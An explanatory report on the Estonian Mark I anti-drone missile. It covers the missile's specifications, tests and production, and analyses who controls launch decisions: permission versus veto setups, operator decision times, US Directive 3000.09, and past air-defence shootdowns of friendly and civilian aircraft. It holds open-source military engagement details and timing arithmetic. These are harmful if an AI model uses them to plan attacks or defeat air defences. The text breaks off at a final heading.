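# Frankenburg Technologies and the debate over autonomous weapons and meaningful human control

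## What is Frankenburg's anti-drone missile, and what does it do by itself?

Frankenburg Technologies is an Estonian arms company that makes the Mark I, a small, cheap guided missile for shooting down drones. The company started in 2024 and is based in Tallinn. After launch, the missile steers itself to its target and explodes there, with no further input from the people who fired it.

For more than a decade, governments at the United Nations have discussed autonomous weapon systems, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. States still dispute the exact wording of this definition. Missiles that steer themselves are much older than that discussion, and many fall outside the definition because a person picks the target. Whether the Mark I falls within it depends mostly on factors outside the missile: the radar that finds the drone, the software that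 labels it, and whoever or whatever gives the order to fire.

### The company and the cost of shooting down a drone

Taavi Madiberk and Marko Virkebau founded Frankenburg, which had raised €40 million by February 2026, according to *Frankenburg Technologies* (Chowdhry, 2026). Its chief executive, Kusti Salm, was the top civil servant in Estonia's defence ministry from 2021 to 2024. He took over at Frankenburg in September 2024, and General Martin Herem, a former commander of the Estonian Defence Forces, joined the same year, ERR News reported in *Estonia's Frankenburg Technologies to test air defense missiles in Ukraine*. Andreas Bappert, a former executive at the German missile maker Diehl Defence, runs technology and engineering. The company says it aims to make missiles that are ten times cheaper and a hundred times faster to produce than the existing industry's.

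Frankenburg wants to make it cheaper to shoot down one-way attack drones, which are uncrewed aircraft that fly into their targets and explode. The best known is the Iranian-designed Shahed, which Russia uses against Ukraine under the name Geran. Russia launched more than 200 drones a day in March 2026, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK leads Europe with contracts for low cost air defence systems*, and 500 to 700 on some days in 2025, according to Army Technology. A defender who fires a Stinger, an American shoulder-fired missile, pays close to half a million dollars a shot. The attacker can then benefit even if every drone is shot down, because the defender spends more per engagement and uses up missiles that factories are slow to replace.

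Ukraine already brings down many Shaheds with interceptor drones, which are cheaper than missiles, and Salm accepts that armies will combine missiles, drones and electronic jamming. He argues that missiles are faster, more precise and longer-ranged, and that only their price and slow production have kept armies from using them against drones.

Frankenburg counts more than 2,000 critical infrastructure sites along NATO's eastern flank and estimates that each would need about 550 missiles to survive one large attack. Those missiles would cost $275 million per site at the price of a Stinger, or $27.5 million at a tenth of that price. All the sites together would need about 1.1 million missiles, close to the million a year that Frankenburg hopes to produce eventually. These estimates come from the company selling the missiles, but they show why it designs for volume first.

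### The missile

The Mark I is about 65 cm long and 6 cm across, weighs less than 2 kg and has a solid-fuel rocket motor. MilitaryLeak's *Frankenburg Technologies Unveils Mark I Ultra Short-Range Air Defense Missile* (2026) gives the fullest description. An imaging seeker, in effect a camera with software, follows the target by day and in low light. A proximity fuze sets off the half-kilogram high-explosive fragmentation warhead when the target is near, one to two metres away according to Army Technology, so the missile does not need a direct hit. The missile can also self-destruct. Cameras work poorly in fog and cloud, and Frankenburg is developing a radio-frequency seeker for all weathers.

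The published figures disagree in places, and some of the differences matter to a buyer.

- **Range.** MilitaryLeak's description has "up to 2 km". The defence publisher Janes has "less than 2 km", in Rozouvan's *UK contracts Frankenburg, Cambridge Aerospace, and Greenjets for low-cost air defence*. But Biggs (2025), in *Frankenburg demonstrates first "hard-kill" intercept between rocket and Shahed-style drone*, has "at least" 2 km. The maximum altitude is about 1.5 km.
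- **Speed.** In March 2026 the company would not disclose a top speed. By June it was "high subsonic", according to MilitaryLeak's *Frankenburg Showcases Mark I Guided Air Defense Missile at Eurosatory 2026* (2026). The fastest jet-powered drone that the missile can engage flies at 600 km/h in most accounts and at 650 km/h in one.
- **Price.** In September 2025 Salm promised a tenth of a Stinger's price, which is about $50,000. Three months later Salm spoke of bringing the unit cost down to the "low five figures", which normally means rather less. The company also describes the missile as much cheaper than a Shahed, a claim that is hard to check because public estimates of a Shahed's price vary widely.

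These prices are targets for a mass-produced missile, and Frankenburg has only just reached mass production. None of them comes from a published contract.

### Tests, production and orders

At a briefing in Tallinn on 22 September 2025, Salm said that there had been 53 live firings and that only half had been accurate. Army Technology's account does not define "accurate". MilitaryLeak repeated both numbers in March 2026, so they probably predate the company's main success and do not show how accurate the missile has been since.

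That success came on 12 December 2025 at Ādaži, a military training area in Latvia, where a Mark I destroyed a propeller-driven drone. Frankenburg called it a full "kill-chain" intercept, meaning that the test covered the whole sequence from finding the target to destroying it. The drone had a wingspan of two metres and was flying at 200 km/h, a third of the speed Frankenburg says the missile can handle. Trade reports put the drone in Class III, a NATO category that normally starts at 600 kg, which is hard to reconcile with its small size. Biggs's report relies on a video and specifications from the company, and it describes one hit but does not give the number of attempts.

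The company has since worked on launching the missile from the air. Defence Blog reported in *Estonian startup Frankenburg tests Mark I missile for air-to-air launch* that the company fired an air-to-air version from a stand on the ground to check that the missile separates safely from its rail. According to Barton's *Airbus tests Bird of Prey UAV in firing of Frankenburg C-UAV missile*, Airbus launched a Mark I in spring 2026 from Bird of Prey, an uncrewed aircraft that had located and identified a target drone on its own.

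Production has run well behind the company's forecasts. At the end of 2024, Frankenburg expected to make several hundred missiles a week by autumn 2025, but serial production had not begun by then, according to Defense Express in *How Fast Can Cheap Interceptor Missile Against Jet-Powered Drones Go From Idea*. Reports differ on whether the missile was being produced at all that September. Army Technology understood Salm to say that two countries were already producing it, but Fiorenza, in *Frankenburg prepares for C-UAS missile production*, reported from the same day in Tallinn that the company was still preparing for production. The two accounts would be consistent if the missile was being made only in small batches for testing.

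Frankenburg opened a factory in Riga on 23 June 2026, as Tööstus reported in *Frankenburg avas Riias raketitehase* (2026). The factory covers about 1,000 square metres, will employ up to 50 people, and assembles the electronics and the weapon system, including the fire-control equipment. Final assembly of the missiles is to take place at a second site, in Ādaži, which was still being planned when the Riga factory opened. Evertiq's *Frankenburg Technologies opens missile assembly factory in Riga* (2026) reports targets of 1,500 missiles in 2026 and a capacity of up to 100 a day by the end of the year. Frankenburg estimates that defending one site against a large attack would take 550 missiles, so the planned 2026 output would protect fewer than three sites against one such attack each.

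Defense Express wrote on 7 September 2026 that the Mark I had gone into production. News coverage from October to early December appears to add no figures for output or deliveries.

Customers and partners have announced mostly development agreements, and none of the four described here is a bulk order for missiles. Latvia's defence ministry gave Frankenburg a research contract in February 2025. In July 2026 the UK Ministry of Defence divided £3.16 million between Frankenburg and two other firms to develop low-cost interceptors. The Polish state arms group PGZ signed a memorandum in November 2025 under which a plant in Poland could make up to 10,000 missiles a year. The British firm Babcock signed another memorandum in January 2026 to explore a containerised launcher for use at sea, as Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *Babcock, Frankenburg plan launcher for 'smallest' anti-drone missile*.

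Use in Ukraine has also been delayed. In November 2024 Frankenburg planned to test the missile there within months, Rozouvan reported in *Frankenburg Technologies plans test of anti-UAV missile in Ukraine*. In February 2026 a company representative hoped to test it between April and June, according to Militarnyi's *Frankenburg to Test Anti-Drone Missile in Ukraine in 2026*. It is unclear whether those tests took place. In September Defense Express, a Ukrainian outlet, was still describing the Mark I as one possible answer to Russia's jet-powered drones. Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia builds about 3,000 of these drones a month. The Latvian sites would make about as many missiles if they ran every day at full planned capacity.

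### Six steps from radar to explosion

The Mark I is one part of an air-defence system, and other companies supply much of the rest. Frankenburg designed the missile to work with partners' sensors, launchers and battle-management software, which combines radar and camera data into one picture and passes orders to the weapons. The missile accepts ASTERIX and SAPIENT, two common data formats that sensors and command software use to exchange detections. An engagement from the ground has six steps.

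| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | A sensor picks up something in the air | Radar, camera or microphones |
| 2. Track | Repeated readings give a course and speed | Sensor and command software |
| 3. Classify | The object is a drone, a bird or a crewed aircraft, hostile or not | Command software, a person, or both |
| 4. Decide to fire | The launcher receives the order | A person, or software if the user allows it |
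| 5. Guide | The missile steers towards the object | The missile |
| 6. Detonate | The fuze sets off the warhead near the object | The missile |

Army Recognition's *DSEI 2025*, an analyst's report from the London arms fair of that name, sketches how a crew might go through these steps. A small radar detects the drone, an operator with a tablet confirms its type and heading, and the launcher fires two missiles to raise the chance of a kill. This is the analyst's picture of a typical drill, not a procedure Frankenburg has published. It also leaves the most important point here unclear: whether the operator orders the launcher to fire by confirming what the object is (step 3), or someone gives that order separately.

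Steps 5 and 6 make the missile what soldiers call *fire-and-forget*, meaning that it guides itself to its target after launch with no further input from the operator. The crew can move off at once, and jamming the link between launcher and missile has no effect because the missile does not need one. But the crew may be unable to call off a missile in flight, as Army Recognition mentions no command for doing so.

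The terms for human control mostly concern step 4. With a *human in the loop*, the weapon attacks only after a person approves. With a *human on the loop*, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it in time. How useful the second arrangement is depends on how much time the person has. A jet-powered drone at 600 km/h crosses the missile's two-kilometre range in 12 seconds, and a propeller-driven one at 200 km/h takes 36. A good radar detects drones from further away than that, so the operator would usually have longer to decide, but would have to veto the attack before launch.

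If software also handles steps 3 and 4, and nobody has to approve the shot, then the radar, software, launcher and missile together select and attack targets without further human intervention. Together they are then an autonomous weapon system as defined above. Changing a setting in the command software could make the system autonomous without any change to the missile.

Biggs reports that the Mark I can also lock on after launch, to hit targets in poor weather, which blurs this division. The seeker of a fire-and-forget missile normally locks onto the target before launch, so the crew know which object it will chase. A missile that locks on after launch first flies towards the place where the target should be, and its seeker then finds an object there. If two aircraft are close together, the missile's software determines which one it follows, so part of the selection moves from step 4 to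 step 5. Biggs does not explain how the missile checks that it has found the object the crew meant.

*Meaningful human control* is a broader idea than any of these. It requires that people understand, limit and can answer for each use of force by a weapon, though it has no agreed legal definition. Having a person in the loop does not guarantee it. An operator who approves dozens of tracks in a night, with a few seconds for each and no way to check the software's output, is "in the loop" but may understand very little of what is being shot at. The operator may also have little training. Bappert has said that the system takes only a few hours to learn and that civilian security staff could use it, so the person at step 4 might be a guard at a power station.

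### What "autonomous" means in a brochure

Frankenburg has said that the missile is autonomous once launched and needs no outside communication, as Overt Defense reported in *DSEI 2025* (2025). Army Technology also writes of "autonomous guidance". Both descriptions refer only to steps 5 and 6. A Stinger is autonomous in this sense too, since it homes on its target without help after a soldier has aimed and fired it, but few people would call it an autonomous weapon system. The word appeals to buyers because it implies resistance to jamming, but it doesn't specify who chose the target.

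It is less clear which steps Frankenburg's artificial intelligence performs. In November 2024 Salm told Janes that the Mark I used AI "to a limited extent" and mentioned a company platform for detecting aerial threats and acquiring targets, which seems to cover the first three steps. By September 2025 Frankenburg was describing the missile itself as driven by AI. That could mean only that the seeker uses image recognition to keep tracking a drone against a cluttered background, or it could mean that software picks out targets. Airbus used the word "autonomous" for its test in a wider sense than Frankenburg's brochure does, since the aircraft carrying the missile searched for and identified the target before launch.

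## What have Frankenburg and Airbus said about human control?

Frankenburg has said a fair amount about what its Mark I missile does after launch, but it does not appear to have said publicly who must approve a launch. Airbus was more specific in July 2026, when it described two ways for an operator to control Bird of Prey, the uncrewed aircraft that fires the Mark I. In one, the aircraft attacks unless the operator objects.

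### Frankenburg's statements

When Frankenburg calls the Mark I autonomous, it is referring only to the missile's flight after launch. Tamkivi, writing for Plural, one of the company's investors, uses the word the same way in *Why we invested in Frankenburg Technologies*, calling the missiles "fully autonomous after launch".

The role of the company's artificial intelligence is less clear. Rozouvan reported that in 2024 the company promised on its website to "revolutionise missile targeting" with an "AI-powered situational awareness platform". Salm said the Mark I included this feature "to a limited extent". Situational awareness usually means knowing what is in the air nearby, so this sounds like software that finds and labels aircraft before anyone fires. Soon afterwards Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Estonian anti-drone mini missile to be tested in Ukraine*, cited the manufacturer as saying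 that the missile would use AI software to target incoming threats, but "targeting" can mean choosing a target or just steering towards one.

If Frankenburg still offers such a platform, the company is also involved in the steps before launch. More recent descriptions suggest that it no longer offers one. Tamkivi praises the missile for connecting to other companies' radars, which saves the buyer from paying for a special sensor. The platform may be software that works on data from those radars, or the company may have dropped the idea.

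None of these statements covers who may order a launch. Salm's long interview with Chowdhry in May 2025 was about prices, production and Europe's defences. Army Technology's *Frankenburg try to shift the SHORAD market with Mark 1 missile* (2025), an account of Salm's press briefing in Tallinn, does not mention launch approval. Neither does Joint Forces News' *Milrem Robotics and Frankenburg Technologies Cooperate* (2026), a June press release about mounting the Mark I on uncrewed ground vehicles from Milrem Robotics, whose chief executive sat on Frankenburg's supervisory board in 2025. According to the release, such systems could reposition themselves autonomously and engage threats rapidly. The companies aim to demonstrate one by about mid-2027.

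This silence is not evidence of a policy. Armed forces normally set the rules for firing their own weapons, so a missile maker may see no reason to announce any, or perhaps nobody has asked Salm.

### The Bird of Prey test

Bird of Prey is a reusable, catapult-launched aircraft that hunts one-way attack drones. Airbus adapted it from the Do-DT25 target drone and first presented the concept in March 2025, according to *Airbus planning further live trials for Bird of Prey ‘drone hunter’* (Jennings, 2026). The prototype has a wingspan of 2.5 metres and carried four Mark I missiles on its first demonstration flight. The operational version will carry up to eight.

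That flight took place over a military training area in northern Germany. On 30 March 2026 Airbus (2026) announced that the aircraft had autonomously searched for, detected and classified a medium-sized attack drone, and had then "engaged the target" with a Mark I. Readers could easily take this to mean that the missile destroyed the drone. But Barton reports that the test ended with the launch and did not continue to an interception. (The text of Barton's article dates the test to 30 April, but its photo caption has 30 March, which fits Airbus's announcement.)

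The flight tested the sequence from search to launch. It remains unclear whether a Mark I fired from a moving aircraft can hit a drone, because Frankenburg fired the missile from the ground in its successful intercept in Latvia. The two companies planned further flights with a live warhead during 2026, and in July Airbus was still planning more live trials. No report of a live-warhead flight seems to have appeared by early December.

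The March announcement does not mention an operator either. One picture caption describes the interceptor "autonomously" engaging the drone. Airbus does not appear to have said whether a person approved the shot.

### Permission or veto

Airbus wrote in July that after identifying a threat, the system sends the operator a request to engage. It attacks once the operator either grants permission or, "depending on the chosen setup, does not intervene".

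A system that needs an operator's permission to attack keeps a human in the loop. If the operator has only a veto, the human is on the loop, and the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it.

The difference matters when an operator does nothing, which can happen because they are looking at another screen, are unsure what the object is, or have lost contact with the aircraft because an enemy has jammed the link. Under the permission setup, the aircraft then doesn't fire and a drone may get through, while under the veto setup it fires, unless Airbus has programmed it to hold fire when it loses contact. Airbus's description leaves out what the aircraft does if contact is lost, how long it waits for an objection, and what the operator sees in the meantime.

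With the veto setup, Bird of Prey meets the earlier definition of an autonomous weapon system, even though a person could have stopped it. Airbus still presents both setups as human oversight. Airbus (2023) had taken a similar position on AI in the Future Combat Air System, a planned European fighter and its accompanying drones. A person would validate the software's recommendations, but at a high tempo would only decide whether to veto them. In the same text, Marc Paskowski promised "full control of a responsible human operator at all times". Airbus therefore seems to count a veto as full control, at least in that programme.

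In another text from July 2026, Airbus (2026) called "AI handles analysis, not authority" a fundamental principle. The text was about planning tools developed with the firm Comand AI, not weapons. Bird of Prey's permission setup would fit the principle well, but the veto setup would not, because the software's analysis is enough to start an attack if nobody responds.

### Who is responsible for which part

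The missile appears to be the same in both setups, so which setup is used depends on the aircraft, the command software, and whoever configures them.

Bird of Prey operates through Airbus's Integrated Battle Management System (IBMS), software that Airbus sells for fire control in ground-based air defence and that can connect sensors and weapons from different makers. According to Airbus (2025), IBMS combines all the identification data on an object and computes a recommendation with a human-readable rationale. The rationale gives the operator more to check than a label alone, if there is time to read it.

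On the ground, the Mark I may work with NiDAR, command software from the British company MARSS. Rozouvan reported that Frankenburg and MARSS signed a memorandum in September 2025 to connect the two, so that NiDAR's operators could use the missile alongside jammers, remotely operated guns and interceptor drones. According to Defense Advancement's *MARSS Demonstrates NiDAR C-UAS Solution at Red Sands 2024* (2024), the software faced simulated drone attacks at an exercise with US and Saudi forces. NiDAR ranked the threats using radar and camera data and recommended a course of action, with a human in the loop.

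MARSS has since added a function called Autonomous Mission Management to allow entirely autonomous missions, according to Barton. Yet Army Recognition's *MARSS Expands NiDAR with Autonomous Unmanned Systems Management to Accelerate Decision Making* (2025) reports that final decisions are to stay with human operators. Both can be true if only movement and surveillance are autonomous. In Army Recognition's example, an operator sends a ground vehicle to a suspect area with a single command, and the system drives it there. It is less clear whether a customer could also let the software trigger a shot.

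Human control therefore depends on decisions by three parties. Frankenburg decides how the seeker follows an object and whether anyone can call off a missile in flight. The maker of the command software decides how the system labels objects, what the operator sees, and whether a veto setup is available. The armed force picks the setup, writes the rules for firing, trains the operators, and decides how many drones each operator must watch. A buyer that wants a person to approve every shot would have to ensure this through the command software and its own orders, because buying the missile does not guarantee it.

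Suppose such a system shot down a light aircraft by mistake. The software maker could say that the customer had switched on the veto setup. The armed force could say that the software had labelled the aircraft a drone, and Frankenburg could say that its missile had hit the object it was aimed at. All of these statements could be true, so to determine who was at fault, an investigator would need a record of the setup in use, the label and the reasons for it, and what the operator did before the launch.

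### How long an operator has to decide

Makers of command software promise faster decisions. MARSS (2026), for example, advertises that NiDAR cuts the decision cycle from minutes to seconds. A simple calculation shows why customers want this.

The distances in this example are assumptions. A sensor detects a drone 5 km from the launcher, flying straight towards it. The missile has to hit the drone 1 km from the launcher. The missile flies at 300 metres per second, the lower end of the range Salm gave Janes in September 2025.

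The drone covers 4 km between detection and interception. The missile takes 3.3 seconds (1,000 m ÷ 300 m/s) to reach the interception point, so it has to launch that long before the drone gets there. The time left for a decision is 4,000 metres divided by the drone's speed, minus 3.3 seconds.

| Drone speed | Time to fly 4 km | Time left to decide | Time per drone if ten arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
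| 200 km/h (55.6 m/s) | 72.0 s | 68.7 s | 6.9 s |
| 600 km/h (166.7 m/s) | 24.0 s | 20.7 s | 2.1 s |

An operator facing a single propeller-driven drone has about 69 seconds, probably enough to study a camera image and ask a colleague. A jet-powered drone leaves about 21 seconds. If ten of those arrive together, one operator has about two seconds for each, which is barely enough to read a label. Ten at once is not an extreme case, since Airbus puts Russia's attacks with Geran-type drones, including decoys, at 192 a day in June 2026.

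The calculation leaves out several delays that would shorten these times. The software needs time to establish a track and label it. If this takes five seconds, about 16 seconds remain for a single fast drone instead of 21. The missile also starts from rest, so it takes longer than 3.3 seconds to cover the first kilometre. The launcher may have to turn, and a second shot after a miss would take more time.

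Earlier detection would help far more than a faster missile. Doubling the missile's speed would gain less than two seconds. One version of NiDAR has a radar that can detect threats up to 30 km away, according to Janes (2023). Detecting a single fast drone at that distance would leave almost three minutes to respond, and detecting ten would leave 17 seconds for each. That version also has four operators, who could share the work. But hills and buildings can hide a low-flying drone until it is much closer, so a buyer cannot count on the full 30 km.

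The example also fits a ground launcher better than it fits Bird of Prey. An aircraft can reach drones further out, and it might be able to follow a slow one while waiting for the operator's answer.

Dividing the time by ten assumes that the operator checks the drones one after another. Approving all ten as a group would be quicker, but the operator might miss a crewed aircraft flying near the drones.

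The two setups also fail differently when time runs out. An operator who needs five seconds per drone can check four of the ten fast ones. The other six fly on towards their targets under the permission setup, while under the veto setup the system fires at them although nobody has checked what they are.

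## Does autonomy in a defensive interceptor raise different concerns?

The moral objection that machines should not decide to kill people largely does not apply to a weapon aimed at drones. There is still a practical objection, because software and hurried operators can mistake a crewed aircraft for a threat. Air-defence crews have made that mistake several times with much older systems than the Mark I, and in most of those cases a person decided to fire.

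### Why a drone is a different target

In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, a report for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, Amoroso and Tamburrini set out three common arguments against weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. The first is that such weapons could not comply with international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions. The second is that nobody would be accountable, because everyone involved could blame the machine's complexity. The third is that these weapons would violate human dignity, because only people should make decisions about other people's lives, bodies and property.

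The argument from dignity has little force when the target is a Shahed, since nobody is aboard. The legal argument is weaker too. A one-way attack drone is military by nature, so the operator does not have to judge whether a person is a civilian, wounded or trying to surrender. Only the argument about accountability is as strong as it is for weapons that target people.

The Mark I is also easy to confine. When launched from the ground, it has a range of about 2 km, which it covers in about seven seconds at 300 metres per second. Whoever switches the system on can know fairly well what it might hit, which is much harder with a weapon that searches a large area for hours.

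Finally, an operator who hesitates over an incoming drone may get no second chance to stop it, and the people under it may die, whereas a commander who hesitates before bombing a building can often attack it later. The Pentagon now applies similar reasoning to approvals for counter-drone equipment. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials in a memo of 5 November to record any delay or denial of a request to use such equipment as a "risk of inaction". The memo covers approvals to buy and use equipment, not decisions to fire individual shots.

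The case for treating interceptors differently assumes that the target is an attack drone. Police forces, farmers and news crews also fly drones, and a light aircraft can be as slow as a Shahed, so the strength of the case depends on how reliably the target is identified before firing.

### US rules for defensive systems

The United States has written much of this case into policy. Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon system before formal development, and again before the armed forces receive it. Some defensive systems are exempt from this senior review if they meet all of these conditions:

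- An operator supervises the system and can step in to end an attack.
- The targets are "materiel", meaning equipment.
- The system provides local defence against attacks that leave little time or come in large numbers.
- It protects an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board.

Exempt systems still need a legal review and realistic testing, and their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human in the loop for any system. Officials and experts often cite such a requirement, which Horowitz (2025) calls a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

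The Department of Defense has widened the exemption. The 2012 version covered only the defence of manned installations and the onboard defence of manned platforms, and it ruled out selecting humans as targets. The 2023 version replaced that exclusion with the word "materiel" and allowed the weapon to be located away from the site it protects. It also added a separate exemption for supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels against materiel targets. Breaking Defense reported the analyst Zachary Kallenborn's view that this addition makes armed robots easier to develop. The addition also weakens the original justification, because a slow decision kills no one if the vehicle under attack is empty.

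The 2023 text may no longer be in force. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. President Trump issued the memorandum on 5 June, according to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), so the deadline was 3 September. No new version seems to have become public by early December.

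Congress may also write the review process into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would do so, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would require systems to record how they selected targets, and would set up a database of autonomous weapons' failures and near misses. Hegseth's memo, by contrast, has officials record delayed and denied requests to use counter-drone equipment.

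The directive binds only US forces, but it is a useful test for the Mark I. It would probably exempt a launcher at a staffed American base where an operator can veto each shot, but not the same launcher at an unstaffed electricity substation, because the exemption for fixed sites requires personnel. If nobody can call off the missile in flight, the operator would also have to be able to veto the shot before launch.

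Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and to limit waivers, which the deputy secretary of defense can grant in cases of urgent military need.

### Why many fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous

CNAS (2021), a US think tank, explained that the directive classes many fire-and-forget missiles as semi-autonomous because a person has already selected the target, even though the missile completes its attack alone.

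This classification applies only if the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that the seeker, when it switches on, will find only the targets the operator selected. The same condition applies to missiles that lock on after launch, as the Mark I reportedly can. If the crew fires at a lone drone, the missile can hardly lock on to anything else. If a light aircraft is flying beside the drone, the procedure has failed, even though the missile works the same way in both cases.

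A weapon's classification depends on how it is used as well as on its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril. The company marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack.

An operator may also select a "specific target group," which under the directive can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a type of aircraft. Approving an attack on ten drones flying together therefore counts as selecting targets, but approving attacks on every Shahed that arrives tonight does not. Just Security points out that a group may scatter before the weapon gets there, which makes it unclear what the operator approved. This is a serious problem for a swarm that arrives 20 minutes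 later, but much less so for a missile that flies for seven seconds.

Airbus's Bird of Prey aircraft can be set either to wait for the operator's permission or to attack unless the operator objects, so it would be harder to class as semi-autonomous. Under the directive, a system with both modes counts as autonomous for review purposes. A US buyer that always meant to require permission would have to remove the other mode to avoid that classification.

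### Five air-defence accidents

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that air defence is a warning rather than a harmless exception. They catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 air-defence systems and looked closely at four systems involved in shooting down civilian or friendly aircraft.

| Date | Aircraft | Air-defence system | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1988 | Iran Air Flight 655 | Aegis, on a US cruiser | 290 |
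| 23 March 2003 | British Tornado | Patriot | 2 |
| 2 April 2003 | US Navy F/A-18 | Patriot | 1 |
| 17 July 2014 | Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 | Buk | 298 |
| 8 January 2020 | Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 | Tor | 176 |

They find that as machines took over more tasks, operators went from active control to passive supervision, a role that is at once minimal and "impossibly complex". Operators watch a screen for most of a shift, but when something goes wrong, they have seconds to notice an error in a process they did not carry out and may not understand.

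Operators struggle to catch such errors for three reasons. The systems work too fast for careful thought. They are also complex, so operators may not know, for example, which kinds of aircraft the software tends to mislabel. And operators tend to trust the output without checking it enough, which psychologists call *automation bias*. Training helps, but Bode and Watts do not expect it to solve the problem.

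At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems. Bode and Watts's boldest claim is that decades of this use have made a reduced human role seem normal, even though nobody openly decided on it. Diplomats may therefore agree on a demanding standard of human control while armed forces go on working to a lower one.

Directive 3000.09 supports the claim of an unspoken norm, though such a norm is difficult to prove. Since 2012, the United States has openly accepted human supervision as enough for certain defensive weapons, which do not need a senior review. The accidents are weaker evidence, because five cases in 32 years show how supervision can fail but not how often it does. Estimating the failure rate would also require knowing how often operators rightly held fire, which armed forces seldom publish.

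### How a Patriot battery shot down a Tornado

On the night of 22–23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot battery near the border was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A Royal Air Force board of inquiry reconstructed what happened next, and the UK Ministry of Defence published the board's findings in 2004.

1. The Patriot's radar picked up the Tornado as it came in to land.
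2. The software compared the jet's flight path with stored criteria and labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew saw a symbol for such a missile heading straight at them.
3. The system sent an electronic query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. No answer came, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery had not loaded the codes for another type of query that might have worked.
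4. The crew could not check the label against the wider air picture, because much of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.
5. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, and both airmen died.

The board found that the criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq might have had. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and had not practised spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

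All three mechanisms are present here. The crew decided to fire, so a rule requiring human approval would not have saved the Tornado.

Iran Air 655 was also shot down after a human error. In the Tornado case people had trusted a wrong label, but here members of a US cruiser's crew misread correct data. According to the US Navy's investigation, the ship's computer correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The captain then authorised the shot.

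The Tornado case suggests that approval is a safeguard only if the operator has the means to disagree. It does not support leaving the decision to machines, since a fully automatic Patriot would have acted on the same wrong label, and sooner. Bode and Watts name three conditions for meaningful approval: the operator must understand how the system picks targets and where it is weak, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice. The operator should also be able to abort the attack.

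The Mark I does not obviously meet these conditions. Frankenburg considers a few hours of training enough, which leaves operators little time to learn the system's weaknesses. An operator facing ten fast drones may have about two seconds for each, compared with a minute for the Patriot crew.

### How much of this applies to a small missile?

The Mark I reaches an altitude of about 1.5 km, so it could not have hit Iran Air 655, which was flying at about 4 km, or Malaysia Airlines 17, which was at about 10 km. But the Ukrainian airliner had taken off only minutes before a Tor missile hit it, and governments might want to protect airports from drones. An airliner on a standard three-degree approach is below 1.5 km for about the last 29 km before the runway.

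The aircraft most at risk are those that normally fly low, such as air ambulances, police helicopters, light aircraft and military jets on exercise. The Mark I's half-kilogram warhead is much smaller than a Stinger's, so a large airliner might survive a hit, but a helicopter or a two-seater probably would not.

Small missiles also raise concern because they could be deployed at many more sites. Armed forces have relatively few Patriot batteries, run by professional crews, while Frankenburg counts more than 2,000 sites to defend along NATO's eastern flank. If each site had one launcher, and each launcher fired at the wrong aircraft only once in 500 years, there would still be about four such shots a year.

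Crowded airspace adds to the problem. Armies are likely to use missiles alongside interceptor drones, so friendly drones may be flying close to enemy ones. Hitting a friendly drone would usually destroy only equipment, but the mistake would be more serious if a missile locked on to a helicopter after launch.

Falling debris is a danger even when the identification is right, because a Shahed carries tens of kilograms of explosive and the warhead may survive the interception. Suppose the missile hits a drone flying at 200 km/h, at an altitude of 1 km and 1 km short of a power station. Without air resistance, the wreck would fall for about 14 seconds and travel another 800 metres, landing some 200 metres from the station. Air resistance would shorten that distance, but the missile's short range still leaves little room for the wreck to fall short of the station. An operator with enough time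 could choose to fire while the drone is over a field. Software could do the same only if somebody has given it a map of where people are and a rule for using it.

### Defensive weapons and anti-materiel weapons

People arguing about interceptors often confuse "defensive", which describes a weapon's purpose, with "anti-materiel", which describes its targets. A sentry gun that guards a border is defensive, but it shoots at people. The Israeli Harpy drone is anti-materiel because it attacks enemy radars, but armies can use it to open an offensive.

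The Mark I is designed as an anti-materiel weapon, and Frankenburg sells it for defence. But an anti-materiel weapon can still hurt people, because in ordinary military usage materiel includes aircraft, ships and tanks, whether or not they have a crew. The older version of the US directive, which excluded humans as targets, leaves a similar doubt, since a system that attacks an aircraft has arguably not selected the pilot. The moral case for interceptors depends on there being nobody aboard the target, which neither version of the directive requires.

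The missile's purpose depends on where and how an armed force uses it. A launcher fixed beside a power station can hit only targets within about 2 km, an area of roughly 13 square kilometres. Its owner can learn which aircraft normally pass and ask the authorities to close the airspace. An object flying straight at the station at night is also suspicious, which helps with identification.

An aircraft that roams in search of targets has none of these advantages. If Bird of Prey patrolled up to 20 km from its base and fired the same missile, it could attack anything within 22 km of the base, an area of about 1,500 square kilometres. That is 121 times the area the missile can cover from a fixed launcher. The aircraft would meet drones far from any protected site, some of them perhaps friendly or civilian, and its operator might lose contact with it. An armed force could also send it across the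 front line to clear the way for an attack, and it would then no longer be defensive in any useful sense.

A roaming aircraft may be able to follow a slow drone until the operator answers. Lack of time is the strongest excuse for letting a weapon fire without approval, and that excuse is weaker for the aircraft than for the launcher.

### Varying the control with the use

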